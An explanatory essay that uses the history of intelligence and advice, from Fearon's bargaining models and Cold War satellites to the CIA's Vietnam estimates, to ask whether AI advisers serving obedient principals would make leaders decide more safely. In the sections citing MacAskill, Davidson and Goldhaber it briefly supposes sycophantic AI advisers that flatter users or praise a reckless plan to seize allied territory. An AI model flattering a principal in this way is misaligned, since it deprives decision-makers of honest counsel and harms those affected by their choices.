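# Whether better intelligence and advice have made leaders decide more safely

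## What intelligence and advice are meant to do for a leader

In government, intelligence is information about other states or groups, often secret, that specialists collect and analyse for decision-makers. Nearly every state has at least one intelligence service. The United States has more than a dozen, the best known of which is the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Intelligence officers recruit informants, intercept messages, photograph bases from satellites and read foreign newspapers, and analysts try to work out what the information means. Leaders also have other advisers, including ministers, generals, ambassadors and old friends, who advise them on how to respond.

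Governments pay for intelligence and advice partly because they believe that a leader with more accurate information and better counsel will choose more safely. This belief also matters a good deal in the debate on AI safety, because some writers expect the most powerful AI systems simply to obey somebody, and hope that this will be safe enough if the systems also give good advice to whoever they obey. Leaders have little history of taking advice from machines in a crisis, but they have a long history of taking it from people, from July 1914 to the Iran war of 2026, and in a fair part of that history the advisers were right.

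### Estimates, warnings and policy advice

An estimate is a formal written judgment by intelligence analysts about what is true or likely, such as how many missiles a rival has or whether its government will last the year. In the United States the main kind is the National Intelligence Estimate, which the agencies prepare jointly and in which any agency can state its disagreement. A warning is a report that an attack or other harm is likely. Unlike an estimate of a rival's missile force, which is still useful a week late, a warning has to come in time for someone to act.

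Intelligence is meant to tell a leader what is happening or likely to happen, for example that a neighbour will probably attack within the month. Policy advice recommends a response, such as calling up the reserves tonight. American and British analysts are supposed to provide only assessments and leave advice to ministers and their staffs, on the theory that someone who has recommended a policy will start to see evidence that it is working. In practice, assessment and advice overlap. A president can ask the head of the CIA for a recommendation, and a judgment like "sanctions will fail" is factual in form but gives the leader a reason not to impose them.

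### Where the claim comes from in writing on AI

The principal of an adviser or an AI system is the person or body that it serves and that makes the decision. In 2024 the researcher Seth Herd made the case for AI that does what its principal says, in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.) A developer who aims for obedience need not specify human values precisely enough for a machine to pursue them indefinitely, and can still tell the machine to stop. Herd thought developers would probably try this whether or not it was wise. A year later, in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, he judged that instruction-following had become the main target in practice.

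An obedient AI system carries out its user's mistakes along with everything else. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* compares AI agents to genies, which grant a wish to the letter but miss what the wisher meant. Even if developers fix that problem completely and the system understands exactly what a president wants, it will competently produce the wrong result if the president is wrong about the consequences. Emmett Shear, founder of the AI company Softmax, worries about this case in *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, where he has in mind a user who means well but has limited wisdom. He argues that until now people have mostly held great power by getting many others to listen to them, and that others eventually stop listening to a mad king. A machine that always obeys removes that check.

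*Should Robots be Obedient*, by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, showed mathematically that when a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that works out the person's underlying preferences and acts on them can always do better than one that follows literal orders. This could be a reason to build machines that obey less, and Shear does want an AI that cares about people and will refuse a really bad request. Herd would rather leave the decision with the human and improve what the human knows. He concedes that his approach makes power struggles and foolishness worse, and that technical success could still end in social failure. But he thinks the odds improve if "semi-wise humans keep getting input from their increasingly wise AGIs". The people in charge could ask the machine for analysis and reason with it, as well as accept or reject its advice.

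Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), also expect that good AI assistants could prevent catastrophic decisions by helping people make sense of fast-moving situations. Qureshi (2025) states the underlying premise most plainly in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a guide for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. She guesses that most harmful decisions happen because people misunderstand their situation, fail to see the consequences or miss a solution that would have been better for everyone, and that people with truly malicious intentions are not that common. If she is right, a tool that checks facts and makes good forecasts would address the main cause of harmful decisions.

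*AI character is a big deal* (2026), a Forethought piece by William MacAskill and Tom Davidson, includes a vignette about how an AI adviser might respond to a reckless leader. A head of state tells her AI chief of staff to plan the seizure of part of an allied country. A sycophantic AI praises the plan and gets to work, while a better one replies that the idea has major problems and asks whether she has thought them through. The vignette ends before she answers. Elsewhere, MacAskill and Davidson discuss the obvious objection that someone set on grabbing power by unethical means will typically ignore the pushback or instruct the AI to behave differently.

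Another Forethought note, *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), drafts rules for the adviser's side of that conversation. The AI may raise harms the user has overlooked, disagree openly, and ask whether anyone should make such a large decision so quickly or alone. If the user still wants to proceed, the AI should help, unless that would break its separate rules against causing harm. Unless those rules apply, the remedy therefore depends entirely on how the user responds to good advice.

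### Six links from a fact to a safer choice

For advice to make a leader's decision safer, someone has to collect the relevant fact, analysts have to interpret it correctly, and their report has to arrive in time. The leader then has to believe the report and act on it, and the action has to be safer than what the leader would otherwise have done. Any one of these six conditions can fail even when the others are met.

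In a hypothetical case, a prime minister's cabinet is about to vote on mobilising because a neighbouring state has moved 30,000 soldiers up to the border. The troops are on an exercise and will leave in ten days. A clerk in the neighbour's railway office knows this because the army has booked its trains home. If the prime minister learns this and holds back, the soldiers will go home and the crisis will end. But the information may not reach her in time, because nobody recruited the clerk, an analyst takes the bookings for a trick, or the report goes unread over the weekend while the cabinet votes. If it does reach her, she may not believe it, since her service got the last exercise wrong. Or she may believe it and mobilise anyway, because her coalition partner will bring down the government if she looks weak. Accurate intelligence might also tempt her to attack, if she has an old claim to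 the land across the border and the clerk also mentions that the soldiers have brought only blank ammunition.

If each of the six links holds nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones held, all six hold about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Perfect collection, analysis and delivery would raise that only to about 73% (0.9³), because the other three links depend on the leader. These figures are made up, and real links are surely not equally strong. The calculation also treats all failures alike, although failure at the last link can do more harm. A report that never arrives leaves the leader no worse off than before, but an accurate report that the leader believes and uses to attack helps the attack.

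Real services also struggle with the early links, partly because some facts are not there to collect. After the United States failed to foresee the 1974 coup in Portugal, Congress complained of an intelligence failure, and Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, asked, "Why the hell should we know better than the government that's being overthrown?" The remark appears in *The Limits of Intelligence* (2010), a Wilson Quarterly summary of work by the political scientist Robert Jervis. Jervis was more concerned with what happens between analysts and presidents. Presidents want the agencies' backing to sell a policy to the public, and may press for it. Politicization means bending intelligence judgments, or how they are presented to the public, to suit a policy. Jervis thought people made the charge too easily, since an outsider can hardly tell a politician who is checking the analysts' work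 from one who is demanding a different answer.

A leader's receptivity is how ready the leader is to believe and use what advisers report. In the interview *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI*, Shulman, a researcher, imagines AI advisers with a track record so good, and so open to checking, that everyone accepts their judgment. Ignoring them would then look less like an understandable mistake and more like falsifying accounts. Politicians could also cite the advice to defend unpopular choices. This might well make leaders more likely to believe advice and act on it, but it depends on the public seeing the advice. Voters seldom see a secret estimate before a war, and sometimes they don't see it until decades afterward.

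Ben Goldhaber describes the most ambitious role for advice. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, he imagines every government listening to AI advisers while the world decides whether to let AI systems design ever more capable successors in a runaway loop. If people rightly trust the advisers, and the advisers share enough common ground for one government to trust the reasoning of another's adviser, then each government would see the danger (supposing it is real) and know that the others saw it too. He acknowledges that these conditions are far from certain. The advisers might flatter their users, and there might be no way to verify that their advice is wise. In a later piece, *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, he adds that developers will have an incentive to train away any concerns their systems raise about AI development.

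### Three meanings of a good decision

Goldhaber's later piece compares the situation to a ship on a river with a waterfall ahead, where nobody on board gains from going over. Shulman's main example is the Covid pandemic: advisers would have told officials in Wuhan to raise the alarm, and would have told President Trump that getting vaccines out months sooner was the way to be re-elected. In both cases the leader and everybody else want nearly the same thing. That is often not true in conflicts between states, where "a good decision" can mean at least three things: one that serves the leader's own aims, one that avoids war or escalation, or one that lowers the risk to everyone.

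The last two usually go together, but not always. A government might deter an attack by putting its missiles on hair-trigger alert, avoiding a war this year but leaving everyone with a higher risk of an accidental launch. A safer decision is one that lowers the chance of war, escalation or disaster for others as well as for the leader's own side.

Better intelligence can serve a leader's aims and still make his decisions less safe. A ruler might, for example, want to seize a neighbouring province. He values success at 10, a failed invasion at −15 and staying at home at 0. If *p* is his chance of success, attacking is worthwhile to him when 10*p* is greater than 15(1 − *p*), so his decision threshold is a *p* of 0.6. Knowing little about the province's defences, he guesses that *p* is 0.4 and stays at home. Then his intelligence service steals the defence plans, and his analysts correctly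 put the chance at 0.8. An attack is now worth 8 − 3 = 5 to him, so he invades. The intelligence was accurate, he used it well, and by his own values he has chosen better than before. But the chance of war has gone from zero to certainty, and his neighbours are in more danger. If he had instead guessed 0.8 when the truth was 0.4, equally good intelligence would have kept him at home.

*Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) calls the AI form of this the "bad principal problem", in which aligning a system more closely with a principal who means to misuse it does harm. Qureshi accepts that better understanding helps people reach harmful goals as well as good ones, and relies on bad intentions being uncommon. Beren Millidge, in *Do We Want Obedience Or Alignment* (2025), is much more pessimistic about the people likely to be in command. He argues that with obedient AI, everything depends on the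 goodness of whoever gives the orders, and that the contest for high office and for the top of AI companies favours ambition and ruthlessness over compassion. Both reason from general impressions of people, without counts of cases. The ruler in the example need not be especially wicked. He only has to leave the other side's dead out of his calculations, which is a more ordinary failing than malice, and better information would not correct it.

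Scholars and practitioners have drawn three broad conclusions from the history of intelligence and advice. The first is that good information makes leaders' decisions safer, because leaders get into wars by misjudging what they will lose or how the war will end. The second is that good information changes little, because leaders decide mainly on other grounds, such as domestic politics or existing convictions. The third is that good information can make leaders bolder, because it helps them see where force will work.

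## The view that better information makes leaders safer

### Wars that both sides expect to win

The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey studied the international wars fought since 1700 and found that leaders on both sides usually expected to win. In *The Causes of War* (1973), he called war "a dispute about measurements", a phrase Kirkus Reviews (1973) picked out as the core of the book. In his account, two governments quarrel over something important, each believes it is stronger, and neither will accept the smaller share. Fighting shows which of them was right, and peace returns once they roughly agree about their relative strength. If they had agreed at the start, the weaker government would probably have given way.

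Blainey meant much more by strength than soldiers. The Hoover Institution's review of the book lists seven things that go into a government's estimate, including what outside powers will do, whether each country is united at home and whether the economy can sustain the war. Intelligence services try to report on most of these.

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera takes the idea further in *Causes of War*. He argues that if governments could foresee the results of wars, they would fight only those that left them better off, and since few wars do that for both sides, there would be few wars. He surveyed thirty wars and found at least some false optimism about military strength before every major war since 1740. For example, in 1870 the French army gave its officers maps of Prussia but none of France, and the Prussians were soon besieging Paris. In 1939 Soviet commanders warned their advance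 units not to cross into Sweden by mistake on their way through Finland, but the Finns stopped them close to where they had started.

Boasts like these are easy to find before wars because historians look for them there. To show that optimism causes wars, we would also need to know how often leaders are just as optimistic but stay at peace. Van Evera says he did not measure this systematically, but from his general reading he thinks false optimism is much rarer in peacetime, when the usual mistake is to overrate the opponent.

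Whether better information helps also depends on where the optimism comes from. Information has a better chance of helping if leaders are wrong because they lack facts that the other side has. But Blainey blamed "moods which cannot be grounded in fact", and a better report may do little to change a mood. In one of his examples, which Lehmann retells in *The Paradoxes of War*, the policymakers of 1914 ignored the Warsaw banker Ivan Bloch. Bloch had published six volumes in 1897 and 1898 predicting that the next great war would be long and murderous and that soldiers would fight it from trenches.

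### A bargain that wrong estimates can destroy

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, built his account on facts of that kind. He began by observing that both sides in a war lose lives and resources, so they would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war produces. To explain a war, one therefore has to show why the two governments could not reach a deal, not just that one of them badly wanted something.

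Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 100 to each, and a war would cost each side 10. Both know that A has a 60% chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better than war for both. This bargaining range is 20 wide, equal to the combined cost of the war.

Now suppose that A thinks its chance is 75%, while B thinks A's chance is only 45%. A will not accept less than 65 and B will not concede more than 55, so no deal is possible. This happens whenever the gap between the two estimates, multiplied by the value of the prize, exceeds the combined cost of fighting. Here the gap is 30 points and the combined cost is 20. Underestimating the cost has a similar effect. If both governments expected war to cost them only 2 each, a disagreement of just over 4 points would rule out a deal.

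| Estimates of A's chance of winning | Least A accepts | Most B concedes | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 60% (the truth) | 50 | 70 | Yes |
| A says 75%, B says 45% | 65 | 55 | No |
| A learns the truth, B still says 45% | 50 | 55 | Yes |
| B learns the truth, A still says 75% | 65 | 70 | Yes |

The last two rows give reason to hope that improving one government's advice could make the world safer. In this example, correcting either side is enough because both began too optimistic. If A had been too pessimistic, learning the truth would have led it to demand more.

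Fearon disagreed with Blainey on one point, arguing that two governments can agree completely about who is stronger and still fight, because one does not know how much the other is willing to suffer. Suppose both put A's chance of winning at 60%, but A is unsure about B's costs. There is a 40% chance that war would cost B 10, in which case B will let A have up to 70, and a 60% chance that it would cost B 30, in which case B will let A have up to 90. If A demands 70, it gets 70 for certain. If it demands 90, it has a 60% chance of getting 90 and a 40% chance of a war worth 50 to A, which averages 74. So A demands 90 and knowingly runs a 40% risk of war. If A could learn B's true costs, it would demand exactly what B would concede and there would be no war, although B would keep only 10 if its costs were 30.

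Governments could avoid all this by telling each other the truth, but each can gain by exaggerating its strength or determination, so neither has much reason to believe the other. To be convincing, a government has to do something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising its army, which can itself cause the war.

Fearon's main example of a mistake about strength is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. The Tsar's government made no real concessions over Korea and Manchuria in the 1903 talks, largely because it did not think Japan would dare to fight. Japan had a far better intelligence service and knew how much its army had improved. It was probably willing to compromise, but it could not convince the Russians of its army's strength. They had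 no reason to believe a mere claim, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

A good Russian intelligence service might have overcome both obstacles, because spies do not need the rival's cooperation and the rival does not choose what they find. This is perhaps the best argument for intelligence as a cause of peace, but good intelligence also helped Japan plan its attack.

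### When both sides know the facts and still fight

Some wars can start without either side being mistaken. Suppose attacking first brings a large advantage, so A wins 75% of the time if it strikes first and only 45% of the time if B does. A then needs at least 65 to leave B alone, and B will leave A alone only if A takes no more than 55. These figures are the same as in the case of mutual optimism, but now both estimates are correct, so better intelligence cannot close the gap. Both sides would still prefer a peaceful division to war, but neither can trust the other to keep to it.

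Fearon calls this a commitment problem. He doubts that first-strike advantages have often been so large, and thinks fear of a rising rival has been a more common cause of war. Suppose the territory yields 100 now and another 100 in ten years, and the winner of a war today collects both. B would win a war today 80% of the time, but A is growing, and in ten years B would win only 20% of the time. Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 to B. Even if A hands over all of the first 100 to avoid war now, in ten years it will be strong enough to leave B only what B could get by fighting then, which is 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. B would get only 110 by waiting, so it attacks.

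A would promise B 160 of the 200, because a war today is worth only 30 to A. But nobody can make A keep that promise once A is strong. A more accurate forecast of A's growth does not help, and might even persuade B to attack.

This is a serious objection to the view that information brings peace. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who judged that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. The claim is sweeping, but if it is even half right, better estimates of strength would have prevented fewer wars than Blainey's account suggests. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build AI far more capable than people. It finds a significant risk of war before one of them succeeds, which it attributes more to commitment problems than to hidden information.

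Still, information can make some promises easier to trust. A government can sign an agreement more safely if it will see the other side cheating in time to respond. Satellites made this possible in the Cold War.

### Satellites, the missile gap and arms control

After 1945 the United States knew so little about the Soviet Union that its newest maps of some regions dated from Tsarist times, according to *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023). American officials came to believe they were falling behind, first in bombers and then in missiles. Some senior officers argued for striking before the Soviet Union grew too strong. In the later 1950s photographs from the U-2 spy plane showed that the "bomber gap" did not exist, but the flights broke international law and President Eisenhower had to keep them secret. Members of Congress doubted claims whose source they could not see and kept the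 defence budget high.

American belief in a "missile gap" lasted until the United States had satellites. In February 1960 a CIA memorandum estimated that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles by 1961. That August the first successful Corona satellite returned film to earth, and American analysts used Corona's pictures to cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. In 1964 they counted no more than 197 Soviet missiles that could reach the United States, which had more than 800 of its own.

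Muszyński-Sulima argues that the Corona satellites ended serious talk of a preventive strike. This is plausible, since fear of falling behind was the main reason for striking early. His claim that satellites also slowed the arms race is weaker. By his own figures, the American bomber force shrank from 1,100 to 800 between 1964 and 1965, but the number of intercontinental missiles rose from 860 to 935.

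The evidence from arms control is better. Neither superpower wanted foreign inspectors on its bases, so the SALT I agreement of 1972 relied on satellites to check that each side was keeping to its limits. The agreement called them "national technical means of verification" and banned concealment that would impede them. SALT II, in 1979, went further and required visible design differences, so that analysts could tell one type of missile or aircraft from another in photographs. Richard Helms, who ran the CIA while SALT I was being negotiated, thought that a major treaty would hardly have been possible without satellites.

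Verification deals with only part of the commitment problem. It works when cheating is visible and slow enough to leave time for a response. A rival that is growing richer does not break a treaty by doing so, and monitoring it by satellite cannot make it keep its promises.

### Do states with satellites fight less?

The political scientists Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke looked for the same effect across many countries. *Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke 2021) counted high-casualty military disputes between pairs of states from 1950 to 2010. These disputes were less likely when either the potential attacker or the potential target had reconnaissance satellites than when neither did, and the effect was strongest when both had them. The reduction was statistically significant, which means that chance is an unlikely explanation but doesn't show that the effect was large. In a summary for the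 Lowy Institute, they report that states with satellites were less likely to suffer a major attack even after allowing for military power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

The result supports the first view, but most of the states that owned satellites in those years also had nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally, which gave would-be attackers other reasons to leave them alone. The data also include only about a decade in which anyone could buy good satellite pictures, so they are weaker evidence about a world in which nearly every government can watch its neighbours.

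Early and Gartzke's explanation is also narrower than the claim that better information makes leaders safer. Most spying has to stay secret to be useful. If a government reveals that its spy has found a weakness in the enemy's defences, the enemy will fix it, so the government is tempted to save the secret for an attack. Early and Gartzke call reconnaissance satellites "public" espionage because they still work when the target knows about them. An attacker who knows he is being watched cannot count on surprise, and both sides can bargain over advantages that both can see. If this is right, the peaceful effect comes from information that both sides know the watcher has, and a brilliant but secret adviser might not have the same effect.

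### What Putin expected in Ukraine

In January 2022, as satellites showed Russian troops massing on Ukraine's border, Early and Gartzke wrote in Good Authority that the size of the invasion Russia would need without the advantage of surprise "could give Putin pause." He invaded in February. Afterwards, they wrote in 360info that even a generally effective deterrent sometimes fails. One war does not refute a statistical pattern. Satellites let everyone count Russian tanks, but they could not have shown Putin how hard the Ukrainians would fight, which was probably his most serious misjudgment.

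Lehmann calls Putin's expectations a classic case of Blainey's unjustified optimism and takes the name "special military operation" as a sign that Putin expected the war to last only weeks. The name is weak evidence, since it also helped the Kremlin play down the war at home. The way Russia invaded is better evidence. Its forces attacked on several fronts at once, and long columns of vehicles stalled on the roads to Kyiv. Generals who expected a hard fight would probably have concentrated their forces.

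It is harder to establish what anyone had told Putin before the invasion. Western officials and journalists have mostly blamed the FSB, Russia's main security service, whose Ukraine specialists reportedly assured the Kremlin that the government in Kyiv would fall quickly. Those accounts rest largely on intercepted messages and unnamed officials, and the briefings remain secret. American and British officials publicly predicted the invasion and met considerable doubt in Kyiv and other European capitals. Their predictions alerted other governments to Putin's plans but did nothing to correct his view of Ukraine. If they had warned him that the Ukrainians would fight hard, he would have had good reason to suspect a bluff.

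If the FSB misled Putin, an honest report might have stopped him from invading Ukraine. But he had published an essay the summer before the invasion arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and his officers may have told him what he already believed. He may also have feared that Ukraine would grow stronger with Western help. If so, an honest estimate of Ukrainian resistance might have weakened his motive for attacking early but would not have removed it.

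## The view that leaders decide on other grounds, and the Vietnam estimates

If Putin's officers told him only what he already believed, a better intelligence service would have had to change his mind as well as inform him. Several scholars of intelligence think services rarely manage this. They believe leaders base decisions about war mainly on their aims, their view of the world and domestic politics, and that a correct report seldom outweighs these.

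Stephen Marrin, who studies how intelligence affects policy, offers the simplest explanation, which is that leaders assess foreign situations for themselves, so analysts mostly repeat work the leader has already done. Their report is redundant if they agree with the leader, and if they disagree, he will usually prefer his own judgment, because he may well have spent decades in politics and met the foreign leaders concerned, and he will have to answer for the result.

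Robert Jervis thought leaders and analysts also need different things. As The Wilson Quarterly summarises him, a president has to sleep at night, which is easier if one policy looks better than every alternative and seems likely to cause fewer deaths. Analysts mostly raise doubts, which a president has a practical reason to avoid, since his uncertainty can spread to the people carrying out the policy and ruin it before it starts.

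Richard Betts argued in the 1970s that the worst intelligence failures usually come from the leaders who use the reports rather than the people who collect or analyse the information. Paul Pillar, a former senior CIA analyst, likewise blames bad leadership for most so-called intelligence failures, in an article discussed in Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012). Pillar had mainly Iraq in mind, but Vietnam is probably the best case for this view, because American analysts wrote about the war for years and were often right, and many of their papers are now public.

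Harold Ford's *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* is the main account of those papers. Ford was a CIA officer who drafted many of them, so he has a stake in how the analysts look, but he quotes the files at length and also criticises the agency.

### An estimate rewritten in 1963

At the start of 1963 the United States had more than 10,000 military advisers in South Vietnam, but no regular combat units. The advisers were helping the South Vietnamese government fight the Viet Cong, communist guerrillas supported by North Vietnam. President Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, expected to have the guerrillas beaten by the end of 1965 and was already planning to bring the advisers home.

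The CIA's Office of National Estimates was much gloomier. In February its staff and representatives of the other agencies finished a draft. They judged that the struggle would be long and costly at best, and listed poor morale, weak leadership and communist agents inside the South Vietnamese army. John McCone, the director of the CIA, attacked the draft at a meeting of intelligence chiefs and told the office to consult "the people who know Vietnam best." Most of these people were generals and officials running the war, and they thought the draft far too bleak. The final version, dated 17 April, opened with the judgment that communist progress "has been blunted and that the situation is improving."

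Three weeks later, protests against the government broke out in the city of Hue. By autumn South Vietnam was in crisis, and in November its generals overthrew President Ngo Dinh Diem, who was murdered. The American withdrawal began anyway, and about 1,000 men left in December. McCone apologised to the head of the estimates office. Ford thinks McCone had lost some confidence in the office because, the previous September, it had wrongly judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put missiles in Cuba.

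This episode counts against Marrin's claim that analysis which agrees with a leader is redundant. Kennedy's advisers already believed they were winning, but the estimate made them surer. The Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, concluded that the estimators were "not only wrong, but more importantly, they were influential." The effect the original draft would have had is less clear. A later CIA writer speculated that it might have given officials serious second thoughts, but Ford, who helped write it, considers that overstated.

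### Bombing, dominoes and war games

Lyndon Johnson became president after Kennedy's assassination that November and inherited a losing war. Walt Rostow, the head of policy planning at the State Department, wanted to bomb North Vietnam until it called off the fighting in the South. He reasoned that the North's leaders would not want to lose their new factories or come to depend on China for protection.

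In February 1964 a group of twelve officials from the State and Defense Departments, the CIA and other agencies began studying the idea of bombing the North. They concluded on 1 March that it would probably not work. Bombing might give the South some time, but the South would still have to improve its own government, and failure would hurt the United States more once it had committed itself further. Rostow reported on the study to Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, but Ford found no sign in the files that Rostow ever mentioned the group's disagreement with him. On 17 March Johnson ordered the armed forces to prepare to bomb the North at 30 days' notice.

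The same order made the domino theory official policy. According to this theory, if South Vietnam became communist, its neighbours would follow. The White House did not ask the CIA's Board of National Estimates, a panel of senior analysts, for its opinion until some weeks later. On 9 June the Board replied that Cambodia might follow South Vietnam, but that other countries in the region were unlikely to do so quickly, and that the United States could do much to support them. Jervis cites this reply as good news that a president did not want, because Johnson had built his policy on the theory. But Johnson also heard the answer he preferred from the CIA, when its director, McCone, told a meeting with him in September that losing Vietnam would mean losing Southeast Asia.

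The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, tested Rostow's idea in April in a war game called Sigma I. When the team playing the United States bombed the North, the North sent more troops south. The American team then had to choose between a much larger war, which might bring in China, and a damaging retreat. George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, asked Rusk why the government was considering air attacks after a game had shown them to be ineffective, but Rusk apparently never answered.

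Sigma II, in September, had more senior players, including McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, and General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Bombing again failed to bring victory closer in the game. The man playing the president sent a Marine force to South Vietnam on 26 February 1965 in the game's calendar, and Johnson himself did so ten days after that date.

Johnson set up one more group in November 1964, to work out how to attack the North. Its intelligence panel again expected bombing to fail. The panel thought the North's government was counting on the Americans to tire first, and that most North Vietnamese lived in villages that could get by without industry. When Johnson met his advisers on 19 November, Rusk, McNamara and the group's chairman did not mention these doubts, and the final report left them out too.

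Ford concludes that the analysts had almost no effect on policy. He bases this partly on what is missing from the files, and people may have said things that nobody wrote down. But Bundy and Wheeler almost certainly knew the result of a game they played in. Johnson also had doubts. On 30 December he cabled his ambassador in Saigon, the South's capital, "I have never felt that this war will be won from the air." He said he would rather send more men.

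### George Ball and the decision to fight

In October 1964 Ball drew on the March study in a long memo attacking the whole policy. He sent it to Rusk, McNamara and Bundy, but Johnson did not read it until late February 1965, after he had approved sustained bombing. The occasion for his approval was a Viet Cong attack on American installations at Pleiku on 7 February, which killed eight Americans. Bundy, who was visiting South Vietnam, telephoned Washington to urge immediate retaliation. The day before the attack, he and his companions had drafted a recommendation to strike the North. One of them, Chester Cooper, later explained that they had needed a communist act "so atrocious" that it would justify the bombing.

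Marines landed on 8 March. On 2 April McCone warned that American ground troops would get stuck in the jungle "in a military effort that we cannot win." He was right, but his remedy was much heavier bombing. He wanted to hit the North's fuel supplies, power stations and air defences. Johnson showed McCone's parting advice to Clark Clifford, a lawyer he trusted. Clifford drew the opposite conclusion, that if only bombing on that scale could prevent defeat, the United States should not escalate at all.

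Accurate but pessimistic estimates could therefore support either a bigger war or a smaller one. Ford describes a similar case from a year earlier, when leaders decided to prepare attacks on the North partly because of correct CIA reports that the South was close to collapse.

Ball tried again on 1 July 1965 with a paper proposing that the United States limit its losses and negotiate a way out. Bundy passed the paper to Johnson and suggested that he listen hard to Ball and then reject the proposal. On 21 July Ball argued his case to Johnson in person. Johnson asked whether the country would lose credibility by breaking the word of three presidents. Ball replied that it would lose more by showing that it could not defeat guerrillas. A week later Johnson announced that he was raising the number of troops from 75,000 to 125,000.

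### Counting the enemy in 1967

Two years later, with more than 400,000 American troops in South Vietnam, the CIA and the army disagreed about how many people they were fighting. General William Westmoreland's headquarters in Saigon put the total at just under 300,000. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, had used raw reports to estimate 600,000. In May 1967 the CIA told the State Department that the figure was probably about 500,000. Much of the difference came from part-time guerrillas and village militia, whose numbers the headquarters had barely revised for years.

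Richard Helms, who now ran the CIA, wanted a figure that everyone could accept. In September he sent his assistant for Vietnam, George Carver, to Saigon to negotiate one. Carver reported that Westmoreland's officers were "stonewalling, obviously under orders." Robert Komer, Westmoreland's deputy for winning over the countryside, told Carver that a total above 400,000 would be politically unacceptable. For months the army had been telling the public that it was wearing the enemy down.

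On 14 September Carver gave way and accepted 249,000, with no figure for the militia. In the estimate of 13 November the analysts lowered the figure again, to at most 208,000, and put the warnings about what they had left out deep in the text. Helms told Johnson the next day that he had considered not publishing the estimate. A week later Westmoreland told reporters that the enemy was "certainly losing."

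Jervis warned that outsiders are too quick to see politicization in such disputes, but in this one, officers from Westmoreland's own intelligence staff later admitted that his ceiling had been political. Carver, however, continued to defend the compromise, and the evidence on the militia was weak.

At the end of January 1968 the communists attacked 39 of South Vietnam's 44 provincial capitals in the Tet Offensive. CIA officers in Saigon had warned on 8 December that an all-out campaign was coming and would probably decide the direction of the war. When Carver forwarded their paper to Rostow, Bundy's successor as national security adviser, he added a note that it did not represent the agency's view. Analysts at headquarters had concluded that the enemy would keep to its existing strategy. On this occasion much of the CIA, like the leaders, had been too optimistic.

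Ford notes that Helms also gave Johnson some very frank papers in these years. The boldest is dated 11 September 1967, while Carver was still arguing in Saigon. In it a CIA analyst judged that the risks of failure in Vietnam were probably more limited and easier to control than most people had argued. Helms sent it in a sealed envelope for the president alone. McNamara, still defence secretary at the time, later wrote that Johnson had never shown it to him. On 29 September Johnson said in a speech in San Antonio that he could not be certain the rest of Southeast Asia would fall if South Vietnam did, but that the history of the century strongly suggested it would.

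### Escalating to avoid defeat

Gelb and Betts (1979) argued in *The Irony of Vietnam* that presidents considered the alternatives, listened to dissenters and knew that their policy had little chance of success. This contradicts the usual explanation that presidents blundered into the war through arrogance and ignorance. Gelb and Betts found that six administrations kept going because they believed they must not lose South Vietnam to communism. Winning outright might have required an invasion of the North and a war with China, which was more than South Vietnam was worth to them. So each president did roughly what he thought would prevent defeat for the time being, and hoped for luck. The book's subtitle is *The System Worked*, meaning that the government carried out the policy its leaders wanted, although the policy failed.

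Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that a president rates the harm to him from losing South Vietnam at 100 and from sending more troops at 20, and thinks the troops have a one-in-three chance of preventing defeat. If he gives up now, the harm is 100. If he escalates, he accepts a harm of 20 and a two-in-three chance of a further 100, for an expected harm of about 87. He therefore escalates even though he expects to fail. He would do so at any chance of success above 20%, so an analyst who lowers his estimate from one in two to one in three does not change his decision.

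Now suppose that Johnson's loss from defeat would be only 25. He would lose 25 by giving up and about 37 by escalating, and his threshold for escalating would rise to 80%. On this reasoning, the analysts who doubted the bombing were mostly arguing about the wrong number, the chance that it would work. The Board's judgment on the dominoes and the secret memo of 1967 dealt with the loss from defeat, and either might have mattered a great deal if Johnson had believed it. However, that loss also included what Congress and the voters would do to a president who lost a country to communism, and estimating that was not the CIA's job.

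There is good evidence that Johnson's advisers thought this way. In the paper he brought back from Vietnam in February 1965, Bundy put the chance that bombing would succeed between 25% and 75%. He added that it would be worth doing even if it failed, because at least nobody could say that the government had not done all it could. Bundy's paper, Johnson's own December cable and the hearing he gave Ball make it hard to believe that anyone had tricked Johnson into thinking victory was likely.

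### Mixed reports and a smaller circle

Still, the intelligence was less consistent than this account may suggest, and a president who wanted to continue the war could usually find an official report to encourage him. Besides the hopeful estimate of 1963, the agencies issued one in October 1964 judging that gradual bombing would probably lead the North to suspend its attacks for a while. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed, and events soon proved it right. In March 1967 Carver assured Rostow that there was a better than even chance that within about eighteen months only the "willfully obtuse" would not see that the insurgency was failing.

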